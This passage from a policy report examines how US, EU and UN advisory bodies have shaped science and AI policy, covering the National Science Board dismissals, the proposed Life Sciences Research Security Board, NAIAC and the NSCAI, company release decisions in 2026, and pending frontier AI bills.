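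The science board's members had also lost a protection years earlier, when Congress ended the requirement for Senate confirmation for 168 federal positions, including theirs, according to Medill News Service. The bill dates from 2011 and became law in August 2012. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026), a longtime advocate for the agency connects that decision to the board's troubles in 2026 and faults researchers for accepting it without understanding it. Senate confirmation would not have stopped Trump from dismissing the members, but it would have given senators a say over their replacements and perhaps more reason to object.

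### Losing money or a role

Even before the dismissals, officials had kept the National Science Board from doing part of its job. The law gives the board a role in approving the foundation's budget. But the board's chairman, Victor McCrary, said the White House budget office had told the foundation's leaders not to share their spending plans with anyone else, including the board. The administration also proposed cutting the board's own budget from $5 million to $3 million, according to *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (Taylor, 2026).

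Congress requires NIH to have a Scientific Management Review Board. Wolinetz says NIH's leaders have historically relied on this board, and on a committee that advises the director, during major reorganizations. Neither had officially ended, but NIH did not convene them in 2025, when it canceled thousands of projects and took some functions away from its institutes.

Congress can do the same to a body of its own. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which had a permanent staff and used panels of outside experts for its studies. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports, including a 1994 study of information security that covered the dispute over the Clipper encryption chip.

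After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they wanted to cut Congress's spending. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment said its reports took too long and other bodies could do the work. Its defenders answered that legislators needed technical advice that did not come from the executive branch or lobbyists. Congress ended the office's funding, then about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law. Attempts to revive it have failed, although the Government Accountability Office now does some similar work.

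A statute that requires a committee thus restrains officials more than it restrains later Congresses. Congress could also require officials to consult the committee before acting, as it did for reactor licenses in 1957. That rule gives officials a reason to keep its seats filled, because they cannot lawfully act without a working committee.

### How binding advice turns advisers into officers

Congress could go further and make officials follow the advice. The Supreme Court explained the constitutional consequences of doing so in June 2025, in a case about the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts that grades services such as cancer screening. HHS created the task force in 1984, and Congress wrote it into law in 1999. Until 2010 doctors and insurers could ignore its recommendations. The Affordable Care Act then required most insurers to cover any service graded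 A or B at no cost to the patient.

Some individuals and small businesses who objected to this coverage sued. They argued that the health secretary could not lawfully appoint people with so much power. Three rules from the Constitution and earlier cases governed the dispute:

- A person who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer. Someone who only gives advice is not.
- The president must appoint principal officers with the Senate's consent.
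- Congress may let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint inferior officers, who must work under a superior whom the Senate has confirmed.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the task force's members "were not officers at all" before 2010, because nobody had to follow their recommendations. Both sides agreed that members were officers after that change. Earlier in the case, the government had compared the task force's grades to private technical standards that a regulation adopts, but it dropped the argument that members were not officers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision*.

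The justices ruled six to three that the members were inferior officers, so the secretary's appointments were valid. They relied on his powers to dismiss members at will and to block a recommendation during the period of at least a year before insurers must follow it. He could ask the task force to withdraw a grade he disliked, replace the members who refused, and ask the new members to change it.

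The 2010 law also called for the members and their recommendations to be "independent" and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. The majority read this mainly as protection from members' outside employers and professional societies. Even if the provision gave members some insulation from the secretary while they prepared a recommendation, he could still review the result. The members kept their power over insurers because he could overrule them.

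This drawback does not seem to apply to a committee that officials must consult but may overrule. The official still makes the decision in that arrangement, which is used for the reactor safeguards committee and in the July 2026 policy on pathogen research. The justices did not discuss it, but their description of the task force before 2010 suggests that members of such a committee would remain advisers. Similarly, the vaccine committee's recommendations bind insurers only after the CDC's director adopts them.

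### Was the science board unconstitutional?

The White House used a similar argument to justify dismissing the National Science Board. It cited *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), a Supreme Court case about patent judges, and said the ruling raised doubts about whether people without Senate confirmation could exercise the board's powers. A spokesperson said the White House wanted to work with Congress to update the law.

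The question is reasonable, because the board's members may be officers if its approval of programs and awards is binding. The foundation's director sits on the board but is not its superior. But Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, told Taylor that the board knew about the ruling and had been careful to call its positions recommendations, not orders. Representative Zoe Lofgren doubted that the ruling applied and said the administration should have taken any legal concern to Congress.

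Dismissing the members also did not fix the supposed defect, because anyone Trump appointed under the same law would have the same powers and the same lack of Senate confirmation. The patent judges kept their jobs in 2021. The Court let them keep deciding cases as long as the Senate-confirmed head of the patent office could reverse them, the law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell explained to Harvey (2026) in *White House cites Supreme Court case to justify science purge*. A similar fix for the science board would let the foundation's director overrule it, but the foundation had lacked a confirmed director since April 2025. A Senate committee scheduled a vote on the nominee, James O'Neill, for November 18, 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Baldwin Call on Chair Cassidy to Hold Hearing* (2026).

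### The proposed Life Sciences Research Security Board

U.S. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, want to give a board binding power over dangerous biological research. Their bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create an independent agency called the Life Sciences Research Security Board, with $30 million a year and up to 25 staff besides its director. That budget is about 200 times the planned running costs of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

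The president would appoint nine members to four-year terms. One would be a full-time executive director, who must be a distinguished life scientist. The others would be five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. None could have been a federal employee in the previous three years. No more than four at a time could be current or former employees or subcontractors of any of five named bodies, including the Defense Department and the NIH institute that funded the bird flu studies. The bill treats a member's own high-risk research as a potential conflict of interest, which could lead to recusal or removal.

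The process would work as follows:

1. Anyone seeking federal money for life sciences research declares, under penalty of perjury, whether the work is high-risk. The agency checks the answer.
2. The agency notifies the board at least 30 days before making any life sciences award. The board may take up a project even if the agency considers it safe.
3. For high-risk work, the board has 120 days to decide by majority vote whether the agency may fund it, and sets minimum safety and security measures.
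4. The agency may ask for a meeting about the decision but has no right of appeal within the government.

High-risk research includes any experiment that may make a listed pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The board could add pathogens to the list, suspend funding for ongoing work, and settle any dispute over what the definitions mean. In an emergency, an agency could fund a project temporarily if the board had not answered within 15 days.

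The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025 and sent it to the full Senate without changes that September. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Risky Research Review Act*, lists the bill's placement on the Senate's calendar as the latest step. Representative Morgan Griffith introduced a House version in March 2025, and AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* lists no action on it since.

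### Would a binding board work better?

Supporters have a good argument that the new board would not depend on funding agencies for referrals. Under the 2017 procedure for pathogen research, HHS reviewed only four proposals because funding agencies decided which ones to send. The board would learn of every planned award and could choose which to review. Robert Redfield and Robert Moffit, writing in the Washington Examiner, add that a later president can easily reverse an executive order, such as the one Trump issued in May 2025, whereas a statute would last. They also note that the administration missed its own deadline of November 1, 2025, for a strategy on research without federal funding. The bill would not fill that gap, since the board could refuse only federal money.

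The board could be slow because the bill covers so much research. Its definition of life sciences research includes any study or use of a living organism, and NIH alone supports tens of thousands of grants. Twenty-five people could not examine each notice closely, so they would still depend heavily on what researchers and agencies declared. If the board missed its 120-day deadline on an ordinary project, the agency would have to keep waiting, because the bill allows funding without the board's approval only in emergencies. A delay would therefore block funding just as a refusal would, even for a study that might help with a vaccine.

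Binding power would also make bad appointments more harmful. Officials can reject poor advice from an ordinary committee. If a president filled the new board with opponents of virus research, or with people who wanted to approve all of it, no agency could overrule its decisions.

The board's legal independence is doubtful too. The bill would allow the president to remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling put such protections in doubt at dozens of other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The new board could issue regulations, and courts might well treat its work as executive power that the president must control. Supporters could argue that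 the board would mostly control the government's own spending, while the trade commission enforces laws against private companies.

The appointments raise a separate problem. Redfield and Moffit describe eight members, all confirmed by the Senate. The bill has nine and explicitly requires Senate consent only for the executive director, though it refers elsewhere to nominees "being considered for confirmation". If the other eight do not need confirmation, *Braidwood* suggests they need a confirmed superior other than the president. The executive director would be confirmed but, with only one of nine votes, could not overrule the majority. An opponent could therefore bring much the same challenge that the White House raised against the National Science Board.

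Congress could fix this by requiring Senate confirmation for every board member. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's 2024 draft of the *Risky Research Review Act* did so, but the committee dropped the requirement in a later version. Confirmation takes time, and senators could leave the board without enough members to approve anything. Congress could instead let a confirmed official, such as the health secretary, reverse the board's decisions. That would be safer constitutionally, but it would return the final decision to the department whose agency funds much of the research.

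### Israel's permit system

Israel regulated similar research by law in 2008, after its academy of sciences and its National Security Council jointly studied how terrorists might exploit biological research. The Regulation of Research into Biological Disease Agents Law bans holding or studying listed disease agents without authorization through the Health Ministry. Research institutions must have internal committees to review such work. A national council, which includes scientists and government representatives, advises on the system.

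Much of the system's force comes from the permit, which researchers need regardless of who funds their work. Neither NIH's funding conditions nor the proposed American board would cover a private laboratory that receives no federal money. The Israeli council can therefore have influence without making the final decision, provided the ministry follows its advice when granting permits. But like the American policy of 2012, the system uses a list of agents, so it can miss a dangerous experiment that starts with an unlisted organism.

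The council does not appear to have published how many projects it has examined, how long its reviews take, or how often the ministry has rejected its advice. Without such records, nobody outside the government can tell whether the council has stopped or changed a dangerous experiment, or whether the permit requirement has deterred researchers from proposing one.

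## What have advisory bodies on AI achieved so far?

Advisory bodies on AI have most clearly affected how the US government funds and buys AI and finds staff to work on it, but they have had little visible effect on which models companies build or release. The most successful was a temporary American commission that Congress created in 2018. Congress began adopting its recommendations before the commission had finished its work. In 2026, when AI models became much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer security, companies made the main decisions about releasing them.

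### A commission with sponsors in Congress

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense authorization act of August 2018. The secretaries of defense and commerce and the leaders of six congressional committees appointed its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The other members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the head of Google Cloud AI and the director of Microsoft's research laboratories, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Congress asked them how to "advance the development" of AI for national security, so their task was mainly to promote the technology.

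The commission advised Congress throughout its work. At a March 2021 hearing, Representative James Langevin said that he and colleagues from both parties had turned its first-quarter recommendations into 13 provisions of the defense act for fiscal year 2021, most of them about the AI workforce (U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021)). A former spokesperson said the act included 19 of the commission's recommendations in total, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). The two figures are compatible because Langevin counted only provisions based on the first-quarter recommendations.

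The commission's final report, published in March 2021, made more than 100 recommendations. The next defense act adopted several, including new AI spending, career paths for digital specialists and a recruiting officer for digital talent. It left out the proposed Digital Service Academy, a university to train technical staff for the government, and CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a think tank commentary, also called for more money for AI research infrastructure. Section 247 of the act required reports and briefings on what the Defense Department was doing about the commission's advice (AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*). FACA does not require departments to respond to advice.

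The 19 recommendations became law before the final list existed, and later acts added more, so dividing 19 by 100 does not give the share of the advice that Congress adopted. Figures for other commissions give a rough idea of what is normal. In political scientist Jordan Tama's study of 51 national security commissions, those set up after a crisis had about half of their recommendations implemented, while those without one had about 31 percent fully adopted, according to the think tank FDD (2025). The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress also created without a particular crisis, had about 35 percent of its 82 original recommendations fully implemented after five years and another 34 percent close to it, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025).

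The AI commission passes the agreement test on many points. Langevin's account is also decent evidence of adoption, since he helped write the provisions and said where they came from. But the legislators who used the advice had set up the commission because they already wanted the military to adopt more AI. They could also act on the advice easily through the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been in those bills, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

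Some other claims of influence are weaker. The former spokesperson told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But in June 2019, before the commission had issued a report, the department had told Congress that it intended to create the bureau. The commission also said that its work had inspired "hundreds of bills", but most bills never become law.

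The commission's influence on export controls is the most important case for dual-use policy and the hardest to judge. Its final report urged the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China. The Commerce Department imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and the two allies announced their own controls in 2023. These measures were in line with the recommendation, but American officials had been pressing the Dutch government to block exports of the most advanced machines before the commission reported. The report may have widened support for a policy that officials already favored.

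Congress also copied the AI commission in 2021, when it created a National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology with similar duties. CNAS describes the new commission as following a successful model. In doing so, Congress adopted the AI commission's form more than its advice.

### Closed meetings and two court rulings

The commission held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020 without opening them to the public or announcing them in the Federal Register. EPIC asked for access and for records, then sued in September 2019.

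The government first argued that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request existing government records. Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington rejected that argument on December 3, 2019. The government then argued that a body covered by that act could not also be an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). McFadden rejected this too in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), decided on June 1. He compared the commission to the two-faced god Janus because it had to release old records on request under the first law and announce future meetings under FACA. He ordered it to open its meetings and publish its records. He dismissed the claims under the Administrative Procedure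 Act because the commission lacked the independent authority that would make it an agency under that law.

The order came too late to open the discussions behind the 13 provisions, which were based on advice from the first quarter of 2020. It did open the later meetings, and EPIC used the chance to comment on the draft final report. EPIC asked for binding limits on how the government uses AI. The commission recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor and a task force to consider legal restrictions, but no limits for Congress to enact. It also declined to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

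### The chairman's investments

In 2019, while Schmidt was chairman of the commission, his private foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with many AI investments. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found this in tax filings and reported it in a 2024 investigation, *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*. The group also obtained emails in which an employee of Schmidt's venture fund asked the commission's staff to suggest people he could meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A commission official replied that they would be "happy to help out". Federal ethics rules bar officials from using staff time for personal purposes, but the emails do not show how much work the staff did.

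Schmidt also had American investments, including in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that he filed a 38-page financial disclosure and that the government withheld all of it. Winters worked for EPIC, the group that had sued the commission. VentureBeat reported that two other members, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained from two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest.

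The Chinese investment is poor evidence that Schmidt's interests biased the advice, because the commission was hostile to China's AI industry and named Hillhouse as an example of what Western countries were competing against. His American investments are a more plausible source of bias, since the commission wanted the government to fund and buy more AI. But there is no proof that they changed the advice, and legislators from both parties already favored spending more. The secrecy did more certain damage, because people outside the government could not compare the chairman's holdings with the advice while Congress was acting on it.

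The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then paid for a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* reports. The project hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff. FACA does not apply to such a private group unless an agency sets it up or uses it as a committee.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

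The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required a permanent advisory committee on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) first met in May 2022. It advises the president and a White House office on AI, and the secretary of commerce appoints its members.

NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists 23 members. Eleven, one short of a majority, worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, IBM and Anthropic. Six were academics, and six came from nonprofit, labor or trade groups. The vice chairman, James Manyika, was a senior vice president at Google, and another member, Jack Clark, was a co-founder of Anthropic. Several members worked for firms that the government might regulate or buy from.

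The committee worked quickly for a body of its kind. After its first report, in May 2023, it began meeting in public nearly every month and writing short memos on single subjects. By late 2024 it had, by its own count, produced 18 sets of recommendations and interviewed more than 70 experts (NAIAC). Its recommendations included a system for reporting harm caused by AI, public summaries of the government's high-risk uses of AI, and a national campaign to teach people about AI.

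NAIAC was cautious about claims of extreme risk from the most capable models. In October 2023 it declared that attention to existential risk should not distract from harms that AI was already causing. The following May, its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) judged the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative" and advised the government's new AI Safety Institute to treat safety as a broad field that includes bias, misuse and social effects. That field also included preparing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and the document asked for much more research. Four of the six members who contributed to it worked for companies, but its judgment on catastrophic risk cites two academics, so company influence is not the obvious explanation. Less than two years after that judgment, Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability.

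### Did the 2023 executive order follow the committee's advice?

President Biden issued an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, about six months after NAIAC's first report. In its second annual report, NAIAC listed parts of the order beside its recommendations and wrote that the order and other recent actions had "fulfilled and operationalized" many of its priorities. This comparison shows only that the order agrees with the recommendations, so the table gives the results of the adoption test for six of them.

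| What NAIAC recommended | What the order did | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| A chief AI officer in federal agencies | Required one at each agency | Moderate. The match is specific, but some agencies already had one |
| A council to coordinate policy on emerging technology | Created a White House council on AI alone | Moderate. The council is narrower |
| A trial of NIST's AI risk framework in at least three agencies | Told several agencies to adopt the framework | Weak. The framework was already government policy |
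| A national resource giving researchers data and computing power | Started a pilot | Weak. The order credits a different task force |
| Easier immigration for AI specialists | Told officials to review and modernize visa rules | Weak. Companies and universities had long asked for this |
| A new academy for digital public servants | Sped up hiring of AI specialists | Little. The order did not create the academy |

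The strongest evidence would be White House drafts from before May 2023, which could show whether officials already planned to require chief AI officers. The committee may also have affected the timing, since officials writing an order in a hurry had a list of detailed proposals available. A Senate bill on AI innovation also cited the committee's work, a modest example of outside uptake.

These gains depended on one president's order, which Donald Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. However, a memo from his budget office that April kept the chief AI officers.

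### The committee under the new administration

NAIAC tried to start again with the new administration. Its draft report, NAIAC (2025), is dated January 22 and covers ten subjects, including the workforce, education, health, law enforcement and AI governance. The draft ties its proposals to orders from Trump's first term. It also credits him with signing the law that created the committee, though Congress had enacted it over his veto as part of a defense bill. Members approved the draft in late January, and the chair, Miriam Vogel, called the recommendations "the start of a dialog" (FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025)). In March they voted to finalize it, and a person familiar with the document expected it to come out within weeks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations*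 (2025). It is unclear whether the final version came out.

The government later acted in line with only some of this advice. The draft recommended a national campaign on AI literacy, and in April 2025 Trump signed an order on AI education, though his advisers may have chosen the subject independently of the draft. The draft also recommended giving the AI Safety Institute legal authority and more money. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission more toward helping industry.

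The committee still exists but shows few signs of activity. In July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no scheduled meetings and gave an email contact for the names of current members. The page's archive of the committee's work, compiled in January 2025, ends with items from October 2024. The page still includes a call for nominations and mentions that members may have to advise on the administration's AI Action Plan, so officials could revive the committee without new legislation. Officials had more freedom to close a discretionary committee at the General Services Administration that promoted the use of AI in government, and they disbanded it, according to The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump's Executive Order*.

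Some advice has moved to new bodies. In February 2026, the Energy Department named the 21 members of its new science committee, including William Dally of NVIDIA and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind (Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026)). Congress has also required an AI Futures Steering Committee under the secretary of defense. The committee must meet every quarter, assess AI's direction and risks, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). It works inside the Defense Department, so it will not provide independent outside assessments.

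### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of outside experts with a power that no American committee on AI has. The panel's role is to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

The European Commission selects the panel's members. Article 68 of the act requires them to have current scientific or technical expertise and to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. These requirements would have excluded Manyika and Clark. Rules issued in March 2025 allow up to 60 members, and the Commission took applications until that September. The act gives companies seats in a separate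 advisory forum, alongside civil society groups and academics, so the Commission can hear from industry without asking companies' employees to judge their own firms' models.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. Article 90 and the articles around it set out the procedure:

1. The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is capable enough to belong in the act's category of models with systemic risk. Models in that category carry extra safety duties.
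2. It sends a reasoned alert that describes the facts and gives a contact at the company.
3. The AI Office informs a board of national representatives and may then demand documents or evaluate the model.
4. The European Commission may classify the model as posing systemic risk, require the company to reduce the danger, or restrict or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

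The EU's scientific panel on AI can send the AI Office an alert without being asked, whereas most committees under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) need an official's approval for their agenda. The AI Office "may" act on an alert but does not have to. The panel also cannot demand information from a company directly and must ask the European Commission to request it.

It is unclear whether the panel has sent any alerts. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts, so the public might hear of one only if officials acted on it and announced their reasons. The adoption and timing tests would be unusually easy to apply to a published alert, because it would have a date and name a model, and outsiders could see what the AI Office had done about that model before the alert. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models began only in August 2026.

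### The United Nations panel

A United Nations advisory body influenced what governments set up, though the result was another advisory body. The secretary-general appointed a group of experts on AI in October 2023. They published an interim report that December and a final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, which recommended an international scientific panel. Governments agreed to create one a few days later in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement. Drafts of the compact had already included a panel for months, so the quick agreement does not show that the final report persuaded them. The interim report came before those drafts and is more likely to have had some influence, although the idea of an AI version of the UN's climate panel was already popular among researchers and officials.

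The UN General Assembly settled the details of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

The panel's main task is an annual summary of research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The assembly scheduled the first for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and specified that the reports be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The agreement test doesn't apply to reports that make no recommendations. A fairer standard is whether outsiders use them, for example whether a regulator justifies a rule with the panel's estimate of a risk. American opposition makes such use less likely in the United States, where several of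 the leading AI companies are based.

### Decisions that companies made

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

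Anthropic's restriction on access to its model resembles the one the biosecurity board wanted for the bird flu papers in 2011. HHS never set up a way to share those papers with approved readers, but Anthropic could choose who used its own model. It ended the restriction within about two months. A company can therefore act much faster than a committee and a department together. But Anthropic also judged the danger, picked who would benefit and decided when the risk had become acceptable, and it had a commercial interest in all three decisions.

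The second case involved knowledge instead of a product. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

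Withholding the methods may well have been right, since publishing them could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the affected systems. But outside experts cannot weigh that danger against the harm of leaving people unsure which systems to replace first. The United States has had a statutory board on computer security since 1988, but neither company had to consult it. The government may have taken expert advice in private, but there was no public process like the one that editors, the biosecurity board and the World Health Organization went through in 2012.

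The four tests measure what happens after a committee gives its advice. No public committee had a formal role in either decision, so neither counts as a failure of advice under those tests.

### How AI differs from earlier dual-use technologies

Companies pay for most frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models. At the 2021 hearing, Langevin traced the field's origins to government defense laboratories, and Representative Elise Stefanik observed that private firms were by then driving many of its advances. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee got its power from NIH's control of grants, but a company that trains a model with its investors' money doesn't depend on grants. The government can still set conditions when it buys AI, control exports or pass laws. An advisory committee could affect a company's release of a model only if the government used one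 of these powers.

The people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that make them. Biosecurity is also short of disinterested experts, but AI committees have more trouble getting information. An academic member cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer allows it, whereas a virologist can judge a colleague's experiment at another university by reading the paper. Excluding company employees, as the EU does, reduces conflicts of interest but makes the panel more dependent on official demands for information.

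AI is also changing faster. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much time horizons would grow at that rate during some of the delays in earlier cases.

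| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| From NAIAC's first report to the 2023 executive order | About 6 months | About 3 times |
| From the biosecurity board's 2016 report to a policy | 8 months | About 5 times |
| From the board's 2023 report to a policy | 14 months | About 15 times |
| One two-year committee charter | 24 months | About 100 times |

If a committee tests a model, writes a report and waits a year for a response, officials would be applying its findings to much more capable models. A model with a time horizon 15 times as long is not 15 times as dangerous, however, and the rate at which time horizons grow may change. Advice about procedures, such as who must test a model before its release, should last longer than advice about what a particular model can do. NAIAC's monthly meetings and short memos partly addressed the problem of speed, but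 they ended when the administration changed. The biosecurity board's assignment on AI models in biology has already outlasted the policy it was based on.

### Three bills and the case for advice

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes them. Each would rely mainly on a new regulator in the Commerce Department rather than on an advisory committee.

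| Proposal | Who would review models | Main power or limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The new regulator, through evaluations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The new regulator, through evaluations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The new regulator, with government evaluators inside AI companies | Government could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

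The evaluators in the SAFE AI draft would address the information problem more directly than a committee could, because they would see models before release. However, they would be government staff working inside companies, and might come to depend on those companies. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the growth rate METR reports, time horizons would increase 32-fold in that period.

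One argument for relying on advice is that it can begin sooner than legislation. NAIAC's proposals reached an executive order within months, while Congress has yet to pass any of these bills. Officials can easily drop bad advice, which matters because the evidence has changed quickly since NAIAC called catastrophic risk speculative. A regulator with few specialists would also need outside help. AI companies might follow a respected committee's advice voluntarily, as two journals did when they held back the bird flu papers.

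The record so far gives more support to the objections. Congress readily took advice to spend money and hire people, which cost AI companies nothing and often helped them. None of the advice in these cases forced a developer to delay or change a model. NAIAC stopped being visible soon after a new president took office, and the companies did not need anyone's advice to make the two decisions of 2026.

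This weakness exists partly because there is no decision to advise on. Congress could attach advice to the recurring decision of whether to license a reactor, but American law does not require developers to get federal approval before releasing a model. The MONITOR Act would create such a decision for every advanced model, and the EU's alert procedure already lets experts start one.
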